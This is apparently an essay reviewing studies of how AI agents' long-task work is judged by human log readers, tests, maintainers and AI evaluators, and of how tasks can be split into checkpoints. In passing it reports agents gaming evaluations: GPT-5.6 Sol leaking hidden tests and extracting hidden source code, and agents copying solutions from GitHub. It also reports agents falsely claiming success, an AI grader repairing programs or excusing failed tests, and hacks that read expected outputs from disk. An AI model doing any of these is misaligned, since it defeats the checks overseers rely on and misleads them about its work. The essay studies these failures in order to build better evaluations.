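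If "no mistake" counts as a pass, the reader passed 23% of the bad runs and failed 10% of the good ones. This is only a rough measure of how well the reader judges outcomes, because the reader was looking for mistakes and an agent can make a mistake and still succeed. But these error rates would be a serious problem in training. In the earlier example, where the model completes the task 2% of the time, about 93% of the attempts this reader passed would be failures.

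Someone who could run the code would probably do better than someone who only reads the log. But other failures are visible only in the log. Badave and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to look for anomalies in the water flow of a cooling unit. The detection tool returned nothing, but the agent still reported anomalies in its final answer. That answer looks normal by itself, but the log has only four entries, and an attentive reader can see the problem in a minute. The reviewers had more trouble with runs in which an agent used the wrong tool partway through and reached the right answer by luck.

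A judge also needs a record that shows what the agent did. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, point out that evaluations of agents that operate desktop computers often rely on screenshots, although the strongest agents prefer typed commands and may leave few screenshots. On one benchmark, GPT 5.5's official success rate was 45.1%, but it was 85.0% when an AI judge could also read the terminal output and tool responses. Part of that increase comes from counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, so the better record alone accounts for less than 40 points.

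### Time spent reading

Reviewers took 8 to 12 minutes per industrial run, and the students who worked on LongRCA Bench typically took 30 to 40 minutes. At $100 an hour, a 35-minute reading costs about $58. Paying one person to read 320 attempts at one training task would cost nearly $19,000, more than nine times the $2,000 at the top of the usual price range for a task. Three readers per attempt would cost about $56,000. Judges who only have to accept or reject a run might be faster, since both groups also had to locate the fault and write an explanation.

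Thirty to forty minutes is probably too short to read one of these logs in full. Most of the runs in LongRCA Bench were travel planning tasks, and the middle third of those logs by length contain about 130,000 to 186,000 characters each. At 250 words a minute, one would take about an hour and a half to two hours to read. The students presumably used the AI-written summaries to decide where to look and skimmed the rest. If readers skim more when logs are longer, the time they spend will understate how much harder the work has become, and they will make more errors.

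Logs from agents that search the web can be longer still. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected logs of 1,243 failed searches, which average 65,100 tokens, or roughly 49,000 words. Reading one of average length would take over three hours. About three-quarters of the text consists of web pages and other material that the tools returned. A reader who skipped all of that material could read the agent's own reasoning in about 45 minutes, but would miss every case in which the agent misread a page.

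How much a judge has to read also depends heavily on the agent. On questions from the same five benchmarks, the average length of a failed search ranged from 24,000 tokens for one model to 118,300 for another. Switching models could therefore give a judge about five times as much to read for the same task.

To keep the work manageable, Liang and colleagues had an AI model propose where the critical error might be, and a person confirmed, corrected or rejected the proposal. Only one person labelled each search, which saved time but left no second label to compare. The team also kept only failures whose critical error the annotators could identify and justify from the log. This selection removes the cases in which a careful reader could not tell what went wrong, which would be the most informative about the limits of human judgment.

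### What happens as runs get longer

None of these studies reports how human agreement changes with length within one kind of task. Too many factors other than length could explain the fall in kappa from 0.91 to 0.67 for it to show how quickly agreement declines with length.

There is good reason to expect people's judgments to get somewhat worse as runs get longer, because causes and their visible effects can be many steps apart. Hu and colleagues examined 619 failures by six computer-using agents and found that an error typically became evident 17 steps after the action that caused it. In one run, a user wanted his usual meal from a restaurant. The agent failed to open his order history at step 3 but carried on, and the error became evident only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished. In LongRCA Bench, the median run continues for 48 steps after the reference error,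 and 28.4% of runs continue for more than 100.

Tests of AI judges provide indirect evidence about which kind of length matters. Zhang and colleagues tested six automated methods of finding the reference step. On travel planning and on VitaBench, a set of everyday service tasks, all six did worse on the logs with the most text than on those with the least, but they did not consistently do worse when more steps followed the error. So the amount of text to search may matter more than the distance between the error and the end of the run.

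Even this evidence depends on human readers, because the methods are scored on how often they match human labels. If people label long logs less reliably, an AI judge's measured accuracy will fall on those logs even when its real accuracy stays the same. The best of the six methods matched the reference step in 24.1% of runs. That is low, but two students matched each other in only 40.3%.

Hu and colleagues relied less on people reading logs by building tasks for which they knew the correct value at every step. They could compare a failed run with these values to find where it first went wrong, and human annotators then verified the answer for the test set. The annotators checked a claim about one step against the correct value instead of searching the whole log for an explanation.

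## Tests, experts and AI evaluators compared on the same work

The error rates reported so far for tests and for human readers come from different tasks, so they can't show which method is more accurate. A few studies have applied two methods to the same work. The cases where the two methods disagree show where each probably fails, although someone still has to decide which verdict was right.

### Working code that a project would turn down

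Maintainers of open-source software projects read each proposed change to the code (a pull request) and decide whether to merge it. METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, compared this kind of review with automated tests on 18 tasks from two large projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. The projects' own developers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the developers' tests, and 38% of its attempts passed every test for the task.

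METR's staff then read 15 of the attempts, looking for five kinds of fault. None of the 15 was ready to merge:

| Fault | Among 11 attempts that failed the tests | Among 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or substandard documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 73% | 75% |
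| Other problems, such as code that is hard to maintain | 64% | 50% |

The tests and the reviewers agreed on whether the core function worked in 14 of the 15 attempts. Other faults were about as common in attempts that passed the tests as in attempts that failed, so passing was little evidence that an attempt was free of them. The tests therefore had a low error rate for the behaviour they covered, but a very high one for judging whether an attempt should be merged.

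The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing attempt fit to merge, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. METR calls this a very rough estimate, and its staff were not maintainers of either project.

Part of this gap comes from METR's choice of tests and would be easy to close by adding existing programs that check formatting and types to the score. A reader still has to judge whether documentation is clear and code is easy to maintain. Both projects also have very high standards, and METR put little effort into improving the agent or its instructions.

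Reading the attempts also revealed that in several of them, the agent had found the original developer's solution on GitHub, where the projects keep their code. METR excluded those attempts.

### Maintainers reject a third of the human code too

In a larger study from March 2026, METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, for 95 of the problems. The main results are based on the 265 changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. METR did not tell the maintainers which changes came from AI, though they may have guessed.

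The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treats that figure as the best score anyone could expect and divides by it, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets a corrected score of 50%. The models' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below their test pass rate before this correction and 24.2 points below it after. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests.

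The 68% is evidence about per-sample judgment. If all 47 human changes were acceptable, the maintainers wrongly rejected about 15 of them. All 47 passed the tests, but developers had written the tests to fit those changes. Some rejections may have causes other than poor judgment, since standards change and the maintainers lacked the automatic checks they normally use. On average, they rated the human changes as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of their objections must have been about details. Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers reject good AI work as often as good human work, which may not be true.

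To reduce the effect of such details, METR also counted every passing change that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way there. The models' scores were still about half their test scores.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejection: poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to solve the problem. The last two are faults in how the program behaves, so better tests could in principle have caught them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more cases where it had not solved the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

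METR also checked whether the tests had rejected acceptable changes. The maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes covering 27 problems and found a wrongful rejection on only one problem. OpenAI's audit found flawed tests in a larger share of the benchmark. The two results can differ because a flawed test may still accept some correct changes, and because METR did not choose its 27 problems at random. In this sample, the tests accepted unacceptable work far more often than they rejected acceptable work.

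### Fifty minutes or eight

SWE-bench Verified includes estimates of how long each problem would take a person. METR used them to calculate two 50% time horizons for each model, one from the tests and one from the maintainers' decisions:

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
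| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The numbers in this table could arise even if the gap between tests and maintainers were the same at every task length, so they don't prove that tests become less reliable on longer tasks. Suppose a model's test pass rate falls by 10 percentage points each time task length doubles, and the maintainers' acceptance rate is always 26 points lower. If the pass rate reaches 50% on 50-minute tasks, the acceptance rate reaches 50% on 8-minute tasks, which are about 2.6 doublings shorter.

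The horizons based on maintainers' decisions also appear to leave out the 68% correction. A 50% acceptance rate is about 74% of the rate for human changes, so it is a harder target than passing half the tests. METR warns that SWE-bench's tasks vary too little in length for precise estimates, and considers only the overall difference between the two horizons robust.

The two METR studies are weak evidence that reviewers reject more passing attempts as tasks get longer. Reviewers accepted about half of the passing attempts in the 2026 SWE-bench sample, where the human solutions averaged about 17 changed lines, and none in the 2025 study, where they averaged over 500. But only four attempts passed in the 2025 study, and even if reviewers would accept half of such attempts in the long run, they would reject four in a row about 6% of the time. The 2025 reviewers also required documentation and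 new tests, while METR told the 2026 maintainers to ignore missing tests.

### Approving a speed-up without measuring it

Maintainers also accept work that would fail a simple measurement. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines changes that coding agents proposed to make existing software faster. It remeasured 30 merged changes and found that 18 delivered the improvement by the study's criterion, while 9 brought no significant gain or made the software slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the accompanying tests could not have exposed this because they also passed on the old, slow code.

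A reviewer can judge whether such a change looks sensible but can't easily tell from reading it how much time it will save, which a timing program can measure directly. Even a short specification would probably have done better than an experienced judge on speed, though the judge does better on readability.

One way to use both is to have maintainers write down what they look for. According to AI Beat (2026), the AI company Cognition built the benchmark FrontierCode with more than 20 maintainers, who each spent over 40 hours constructing tasks. A maintainer of the project wrote a rubric for each task, with criteria including correct behaviour, good tests and changes that stay within the scope of the request.

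### Three time horizons for one model

The tasks in METR's main time-horizon suite are longer than most SWE-bench problems, and their tests can leave a model's score almost undetermined. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same standard agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

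The estimated horizon depends on what METR does with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | |

METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure. That may underestimate the model, since an agent that cheated might also have been able to finish honestly. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which implies that METR judged every attempt at them to be cheating. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says that this review did not alter its conclusions.)

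The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, even though every task has a programmatic scorer. To choose between the estimates, someone has to judge from the process which successful runs were legitimate. A developer can close a particular loophole, as Epoch AI did in MirrorCode by scoring programs on a separate system, but until then the tests depend on judgments of long trajectories.

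### An AI evaluator for whole programs

The Qwen Team's AI evaluator, from *The Verification Horizon*, does the work of both a test writer and a reviewer. It turns the written description of a program into a checklist of required functions, examines the finished program, and reports the share of checklist items that pass and an overall quality score.

The Qwen Team measured the evaluator's accuracy on 104 tasks from NL2Repo, a benchmark of complete programs for which tests already exist. For each task, the team collected up to four programs written by different AI models and checked whether the evaluator gave its highest overall score to the program that passed the most tests. Random choice among four would succeed about 25% of the time. The team also measured regret, the best program's test score minus the chosen program's.

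The first version of the evaluator often just read the code and approved programs that looked plausible but did not work. The team rewrote its instructions five times:

| Version | Main change to the instructions | Picked the best | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run tests instead of only reading | 57.9% | 8.6 points |
| 2 | Try the whole program from end to end | 63.9% | 8.8 points |
| 3 | Do not repair the program or excuse its faults | 62.4% | 8.1 points |
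| 4 | Read only the relevant code | 67.4% | 8.9 points |
| 5 | Follow far more detailed rules | 59.6% | 9.8 points |

The third change addressed a problem that ordinary tests do not have. The evaluator sometimes fixed bugs in the program before scoring it, or dismissed a failed test by arguing that the program's different behaviour was acceptable. Dismissing a failed test could be right on an open-ended task, where several behaviours may be fine, but the Qwen Team found that it inflated scores by hiding real defects.

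The fourth version picked the best program more often than the first, yet its regret was slightly higher, so its wrong picks must have been worse on average. Chance could explain some of the differences between versions. When the team repeated the evaluation with another model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, how often it picked the best program varied by about 10 percentage points from run to run, more than the drop from the fourth version to the fifth.

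With the fourth set of instructions, the strongest evaluator, Claude Opus 4.7, picked the best program 70.4% of the time, with an average regret of 5.2 points. It ordered about 79% of pairs as the tests did, counting ties as half right. Reinforcement learning depends on such rankings, but these candidates came from several models, and the team chose them to have widely different test scores. Attempts by one model in training would often be closer in quality and harder to rank.

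The evaluator, Claude Opus 4.7, also accepted a lot of work that the tests would fail. An overall score of 8 or more was meant to indicate a passing program, but the 139 programs it scored that high passed an average of 61.5% of their tests. The 30 programs it scored 10 or higher averaged 72.1%.

### One overall score or a checklist

The Qwen Team says that the overall score follows the test results much more closely than the checklist score does, and therefore uses the overall score for training. This would suggest that a holistic verdict can beat a list of criteria. The published results support it only partly. Across the five versions of the instructions, the correlations with test scores were:

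| Version | Overall score | Checklist score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.503 |
| 2 | 0.525 | 0.623 |
| 3 | 0.556 | 0.599 |
| 4 | 0.598 | 0.562 |
| 5 | 0.541 | 0.516 |

The checklist did better in the first three versions, and its score in version 2 was the highest of all ten. The overall score did better for all four models tested with version 4, but never by more than 0.05. On this evidence, neither way of scoring has a clear advantage.

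A more basic problem is that the study treats the tests as the right answer. Fixed tests cannot cover every design, so the evaluator may have been right in some of the disagreements, but the study would still count those cases as its errors. The comparison can therefore show how far an AI judge can replace existing tests, but not where it does better than they do. To find that out, experts would have to examine the programs on which the evaluator and the tests disagreed.

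### Half the data or all of it

The Qwen Team offers a second kind of evidence by training a model on programs that the evaluator approved. It began with 19,050 records of an AI model building programs, after simple rules had removed obvious failures such as empty or unfinished output. The evaluator approved 9,294 of them. The team compared training on 9,139 approved records with training on a random sample of the same size and on the full set:

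| Training data | Final score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 11.41 |
| Random sample of 9,139 | 21.61 |
| 9,139 that the evaluator approved | 23.52 |
| All 19,050, unfiltered | 24.75 |

The model trained on the approved records scored 1.91 points higher than the one trained on the random sample. That could be a real benefit, but scores changed by more than this during training. The model trained on all the data scored 23.14, 21.15 and 24.75 at successive checkpoints. Early in training, the model trained on approved records scored lower than the one trained on the random sample.

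Most of the improvement over the original model came from having examples at all. Using all the examples gave the best final score without an evaluator, though it required more training. The team concludes that the evaluator is most useful when examples are scarce.

This method also tests the evaluator less severely than reinforcement learning would. The evaluator reviewed finished records once, and the model that produced them was not learning from its verdicts. The result is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the evaluator would remain if an agent were trained against it.

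### Experts comparing professional work

Outside programming, there is often no test for the work, so researchers compare judges with one another. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers, turned their own work into tasks for AI models. The results may be documents, spreadsheets, slides or videos. Half of the 220 public tasks would take a professional five hours or more, and the longest would take 100 hours.

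Experts in the same occupation then compared AI-made results with the human one, without being told which was which. The style sometimes revealed the source anyway, and the model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

A grader chooses the AI's result (1), the human's (0) or a tie (0.5). Patwardhan and colleagues define the agreement between two verdicts *H*₁ and *H*₂ as

*A* = 1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

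so a tie and a clear preference count as half agreement. Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time on average. An automated grader built on GPT-5 agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time. Coin flips would give 50%.

The 70.8% agreement between experts would mean that an expert is right about 82% of the time and the AI grader about 74%, if ties were rare, one result in each pair was truly better and the graders' mistakes were independent. It is doubtful that one result was always truly better, because graders also considered style and appearance. When new experts rated GPT-5 results that had lost to the human one, they preferred GPT-5's result in about 23% of ratings.

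Experts agreed more with each other, and the AI grader agreed more with experts, when judging weaker models, whose results are easier to tell from a professional's. So judging can get harder as agents improve, even if the tasks stay the same. The AI grader also agreed less with experts about the stronger OpenAI models, possibly because AI models tend to favour their own output. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 tasks from automated grading for practical reasons, such as needing internet access or software the grader could not run.

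The study reports that AI models won less often on longer tasks, but it does not break down the graders' agreement by task length. Such a breakdown would be hard to interpret because experts may agree more on long tasks if the AI's work is visibly worse there, even though two pieces of similar quality would be harder to judge at the same length.

### An hour or two for each verdict

An expert's first comparison on a GDPval task took 109 minutes on average, about 27% of the estimated 404 minutes needed to do the task. Across all comparisons, the average was only "over an hour", perhaps because graders who return to a task already know the request and its files. If so, the judging time *J* falls with repetition, and the break-even formula somewhat overstates the time needed to judge many attempts at one task.

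Judging still uses up most of the time AI saves. GPT-5 produced its results about 90 times as fast as a professional, but if an expert has to review each result and redo the task whenever the AI's version is worse, the process is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, the process would be slower than working without AI. Patwardhan and colleagues leave out the time a supervisor would spend reviewing a professional's work, which makes AI look somewhat worse than it should.

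*WorkFactory* (2026), a study on training agents for professional work, reports scores on a version of GDPval in which an AI judge compares two submissions. The judge is instructed to inspect both sets of files and not to guess which model made them. The study calculates a confidence interval for each score by resampling the tasks, so the interval does not account for any consistent bias in the judge. METR suspects that its findings about SWE-bench also apply to GDPval.

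### When experts barely agree

Experts seem to agree even less about research. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five people with relevant expertise judged each of 10 pairs of AI-generated research reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed only 58% of the time, not much better than chance. An AI judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time and with the majority on 8 of the 10 pairs.

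An AI judge can match each expert better than the experts match one another if its verdicts are less erratic. Suppose each expert picks the better report 70% of the time, independently of the others. Two experts would then agree 58% of the time, while a perfect judge would agree with each expert 70% of the time. The closer match could also come from a preference that the AI judge shares with many of the experts, such as one for polished writing. With only 10 pairs, the 68% has a confidence interval of 54% to 80%, so it is uncertain whether the AI judge did better than a typical expert.

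We would expect lower agreement on a more open-ended task. GDPval's graders considered 89% of its tasks well specified, while researchers often disagree about what makes a research report good. However, the two studies used different experts and materials, so the difference between 71% and 58% may have other causes.

### Asking the person who has just done the work

Most of the tasks in these comparisons take a skilled person between a few minutes and a few days. Even at those lengths, maintainers reject about half of the code that passes its tests, and experts disagree in about three out of ten comparisons. The SWE-bench result comes from some of the shortest tasks, so tests can miss much of what people want even when the work is short. The studies don't show how much worse either method becomes when a project takes months, partly because having experts judge long work is so expensive.

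*Benchmarking Real Work*, posted in May 2026 by zef, a founder at Fulcrum Research, proposes a less time-consuming way to collect expert judgments. Before starting an ordinary task, an engineer saves a copy of the code and a rough note of the goal. Afterward, an AI model expands the note into full instructions and drafts criteria for an AI judge, and the engineer checks them. An agent then attempts the same task from the saved copy. The engineer can judge the result quickly because they have just worked through the same problems.

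According to the post, a verdict should take less than 5% of the time needed to do the task and prepare its criteria. That would be far less than the 27% in GDPval, but it is an untested guess. The engineer may also prefer an agent's solution that resembles their own, and would have to be available for every new judgment. The post acknowledges that exploratory research and strategy documents may remain hard to judge even this way.

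Epoch AI has suggested using judgments that people already make for other reasons. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria they used for the human contestants. With this approach, no one has to invent a new standard, though someone still has to read each solution.

If each verdict takes 5% as long as the task, twenty verdicts take as long as doing the task once, which is roughly the limit that the post recommends. This is enough to compare a few finished agents. For a 500-hour project, each verdict would take 25 hours, and judging 320 training attempts would take 8,000 hours. The proposal could therefore supply accurate verdicts for checking an AI judge on long tasks, but the AI judge would have to score most of the attempts.

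## Dividing a specification into checkpoints

If it is too expensive to have experts judge hundreds of attempts at a 500-hour project, a developer may go back to written tests. One way to make the tests easier to write is to divide the project into stages, write a checker for each stage and combine the results into one score. Each checker then covers a much shorter piece of work, and an agent that completes only half the stages still gets some credit.

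### Moving a shop's records

Suppose an agent has to move an online shop's records, 10,000 customers and 50,000 orders, to a new database. A developer might write five checkers:

| Stage | What the checker tests |
|---|---|
| Export the old records | The files contain 10,000 customers and 50,000 orders |
| Merge duplicate customers | No two customers in the merged file share an email address |
| Convert dates and prices | Every date and price is in the new format |
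| Load the records | Every converted record is in the new database |
| Rebuild the sales report | Monthly totals match those in the old report |

With equal weights, an agent that completes the first three of five stages and then runs out of time scores 0.6. A single test of the sales report would give it 0, the same as an agent that did nothing. The checker results are also evidence that the trouble began with loading. That could save a lot of reading, since the students who worked on LongRCA Bench often disagreed about where a run went wrong.

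Suppose the agent merges duplicates by deleting all but one record for each customer, but leaves some orders attached to the deleted records. All five checkers pass, because none tests which customer placed an order. The fault appears only when a customer finds her order history empty. A test that every order belongs to an existing customer would catch this, but a developer who writes checkers one stage at a time can easily overlook that test because it involves both customers and orders. SpecBench's tests of single features missed faults of the same kind.

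The checkers can also reject correct work. An agent could load everything first and merge the duplicates inside the new database. The final records might be identical, but there would be no merged file for the checker to inspect.

The developer also cannot write a checker for a stage they did not foresee. If the old database turns out to mix two time zones, the migration needs an extra stage to correct the times, but an agent that adds it gets no points. The agent may even lose points, because the correction can move some orders into a different month and change the monthly totals.

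### Partial credit on hand-built tasks

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, give partial credit on 46 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, such as repairing a climate-data pipeline or reproducing a published experiment. The grader gives each subtask *k* a score *r*_k between 0 and 1 and computes

*R* = Σ *w*_k *r*_k / Σ *w*_k

The weights *w*_k are equal by default, though the final goal sometimes gets a larger one. The grader runs after the agent has finished and examines only what is left, such as files and test results. The agent can therefore work in any order, as long as the evidence still exists at the end.

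A task counts as passed if *R* is at least 0.95. Grok 4.5, the best of 17 models in the first results of July 2026, passed 28.3% of the tasks, and the average across models was 6.4%. Of all runs, 62.8% earned some credit without passing. If a pass required a perfect score, Grok 4.5 would drop from 13 tasks to 9, because the grader found something wrong in four of the 13. Ten of the models had no perfect scores, so only partial credit distinguishes them.

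The team designed these tasks individually and kept 46 of 120 candidates. Each has a deliberately broken project, a complete solution and hidden tests that generate harder inputs, for example with renamed fields or missing values. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* that this approach takes a lot of work to scale, because every task needs a plausible project, a reproducible solution, robust hidden tests and a grader for partial progress. Dividing the tasks added the last of these requirements, which a pass/fail benchmark would not have.

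The new version has 77 tasks and allows three hours instead of 90 minutes. GPT-6 Astra, the best model, passes 48.1% at the 0.95 threshold. The tasks, models and time limit all changed, so the rise from 28.3% does not measure improvement on a fixed test.

Thirty of the added tasks are easier to specify because each starts from a working scientific or engineering program. As in MirrorCode, the agent has to write a program that behaves the same way. The team runs the original program on several scenarios, shows the agent six of the results and holds back three for grading. These tasks also share one six-stage scale for partial credit, so nobody has to invent new stages for each task.

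On these 30 tasks, the average score is 0.221 with pass/fail grading and 0.653 with partial credit. Li and colleagues interpret the gap as useful progress that pass/fail grading discards. Some of it probably is, but the size of the gap also depends on how many points the early stages are worth. For example, one task is to reproduce how the security library OpenSSL validates certificates. A validator that earns 65% of the points may still accept invalid certificates, which would make it useless.

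The team also ran the grader every 30 minutes and found that agents can lose progress. In 65 runs, the final score was more than 0.05 below the score at 30 or 60 minutes. Most of these runs were on games and puzzles, where a later move can spoil earlier work. A checker that runs only once, at the end of its stage, would miss these losses.

### Testing earlier behaviour again

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) divides 69 programming tasks into 574 steps. One task asks for an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua, then for upgrades through to version 5.5. The agent starts each step from the code it wrote in the previous ones. Each step has its own pass/fail verifier, which checks the new requirements, and most of these verifiers also retest earlier behaviour.

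The steps follow a fixed order, but that order rules out fewer valid solutions than the migration checkers do. Each step is a request that a developer might make, and the verifiers mostly test the program from outside, through its commands or file formats, so the agent can organise the code in any way.

Claude Opus 5.5, the best of nine models, passes 56.8% of the steps but solves only 18.5% of the tasks, because a solved task requires every step to pass. The median task has eight steps. If steps were independent, a model with a 56.8% chance of passing each one would pass all eight about 1% of the time. The actual solve rate is much higher because successes cluster. Across all nine models, a step passes 70.2% of the time after a passed step and 14.1% of the time after a failed one.

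Some of this clustering comes from differences in difficulty between tasks. But because of retesting, one unrepaired fault from step 2 can also make every later step fail, even if the agent makes no new mistakes. A row of failed checkpoints may therefore be weaker evidence of where the agent has trouble than it seems. Zeng and colleagues propose a further experiment that would separate inherited faults from new ones by starting each step from a correct solution to the earlier ones.

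Errors in the verifiers compound too. If each of eight verifiers independently rejected good work 2% of the time, a faultless agent would fail 15% of the tasks.

Zeng and colleagues reduced the work of writing 574 verifiers by using existing material wherever they could, including official test suites, published standards and recorded behaviour of the original programs. Every step still needed a reference solution, and the one for the first step of the PHP task alone is about 37,000 lines of C. Engineers with at least five years' experience reviewed each task in two rounds. The retests also need revision as a task progresses. For example, Lua 5.3 changes some numerical results, so a correct 5.3 interpreter can fail a test that was right for Lua 5.2.

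The team also attacked its own verifiers and added a check after each attack that succeeded. In one task, a small program that read the expected outputs from disk passed 62 of 133 cases. In another, storing the answers to repeated inputs made a cryptographic function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. Dividing a task gives an agent more verifiers to attack, and the work of defending them is part of the specification cost *S*.

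A developer can't avoid this work by asking the agent whether it has finished a step. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the step was complete and mentioned no problem.

### Generating stages from a known answer

Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, reduce the work for each task by starting with the correct data. A generator program creates a complete and correct dataset, such as a shop's customers, products and transactions. It writes the data to ordinary files, then damages them, for instance by duplicating some rows and deleting others, and records each change. The agent sees only the damaged files and has to produce correct results from them. Since the generator has the undamaged data, it can compute the right result for every stage. In the shop migration, it would have the true customer for each order, so checking the loaded orders against the original data would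 expose those attached to deleted records.

The progress score for the agent's current files *s* is

Φ(*s*) = Σ *w*_v *c̃*_v(*s*)

The weights *w*_v add up to 1, and *c̃*_v is the lowest score among stage *v* and all the stages it depends on, which limits the credit for work built on a faulty stage. If the shop migration scores 0.5 for merging and 1 for everything else, and each stage depends on the one before it, then merging and the three stages after it count as 0.5 each. Φ is then 0.6, while a simple average would give 0.9.

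Progress scores help most on tasks that a model almost never completes, where a group of attempts often contains no success to learn from. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a group of eight will all fail 66% of the time, and at a 1% chance this rises to 92%. A progress score can still rank the failures, so developers don't need to restrict training to tasks that the model already completes in 2–3% of attempts.

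In TEV, the reward is 1 for passing plus 0.25Φ. A pass earns 1.25, and an attempt that doesn't pass earns at most 0.25, so no partial result can beat a finished one. But a cautious approach that never passes can still earn more on average than one that sometimes does. Reliably getting 80% of the way earns 0.2, while passing 10% of the time and otherwise making no progress averages 0.125.

Coding agents wrote the generators, and the researchers reviewed them. A generator can then make a new environment in a median of 30 seconds of computing, without calling an AI model. Each of the 1,170 environments had to pass eight automatic checks. For example, 14 ways of gaming the grader all had to score zero, and two separately written solvers had to produce identical results.

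Making a task larger also takes little effort. For the generators that the team ran at three sizes, the median amount of input data grew from 51 to 586 kilobytes while the stages remained the same. A task with new kinds of stages needs a new generator, so *S* stays almost flat as the input grows but rises as new kinds of stages are added.

In a controlled comparison, a small Qwen model trained with progress rewards had an average graded score of 0.29 on a separate benchmark, compared with 0.25 for both the untrained model and one trained only with pass-or-fail rewards. The share of attempts that fully solved a task hardly differed, at 7% with progress rewards and 6% without them. The evidence that progress rewards increase partial progress is therefore stronger than the evidence that they help models finish tasks. Progress rewards also reduced the computation per training step by almost half.

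An agent that finishes the task gets the same reward whichever route it takes, because the reward depends only on the files it leaves. If an agent starts with later stages and doesn't finish, it may get little credit, because those stages depend on earlier ones. The method also requires a correct answer that a program can construct, so Hu and colleagues excluded open-ended tasks that ask an agent to improve something.

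### Estimating progress without writing stages

If the final answer is known, developers may not need to define stages. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to answer questions by searching documents. After each search or page view, it gives the log so far to a frozen copy of the starting model and measures the probability that this copy assigns to the correct answer. A useful page should raise that probability.

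Let *d*_k be the remaining gap after *k* actions, which is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens plus a small constant. The credit for the next action is

δ_k = log(*d*_k / *d*_k+1)

Reducing the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 earns a credit of 0.69, while reducing it from 5.1 to 5.0 earns only 0.02. The credits add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the first gap to the last, so useless searches can't raise the total. In training, Tao and colleagues spread the credit over several actions, because a search may turn up a link that helps only once the agent opens it. They also keep the reward for a correct final answer.

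On a benchmark of difficult searches, a small Qwen model scored 7.2 before training, 30.0 after training on final answers alone and 35.6 with TRACE. The corresponding scores for a larger model were 8.4, 36.4 and 42.6. The credit has to stay fairly local, because spreading it over too many later actions reduced the small model's score to 28.9, slightly below the result from final answers alone.

Tao and colleagues tested TRACE only on questions with short, known answers, and say that it may be less suitable for outputs that are long, structured or open-ended. They give the example of a code change across several files, which usually has many correct versions. An agent close to one of these may not have made the reference version more probable, so TRACE would give it little credit. For such tasks they suggest measuring progress by running the code or by dividing the task into checkable subgoals,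 which would again require someone to write checkpoints.

### When division saves work

Dividing a program into modules can greatly reduce the number of tests it needs. The program in the earlier example has a hundred features, which form 4,950 pairs. With ten modules of ten features each, only 450 of those pairs lie within a module. If the modules affect one another only through narrow interfaces, testing each pair of modules once adds 45 tests, for a total of 495, a tenth of the original number.

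If features in different modules can interfere directly, the other 4,500 pairs still need tests. In that case, dividing the specification only moves those tests out of the module checkers and into a separate set that a developer can easily forget.

Dividing a specification also saves work when something already supplies the right result for each stage, such as an official test suite, a working program or the hidden data in TEV. Without such a source, the developer has to work out a correct result for every stage as well as for the whole task. That extra work may still be worthwhile in training, where partial credit provides a better signal.

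A research project can also have stages: choosing a question, designing an experiment, running it and interpreting the results. A computer can check that the experiment ran, but nobody can write a program that reliably decides whether the question was worth asking. An early result may change what the later stages should be. Dividing the project doesn't make these parts easier to specify, but it lets a judge spend time on them instead of on checking that the experiment ran.

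## Dividing a judgment into smaller questions

A judge can divide the work too. Three proposals from 2018 describe how a person could use AI models to judge something too long to read. Suppose the person has an hour to judge a code change of 50,000 lines.

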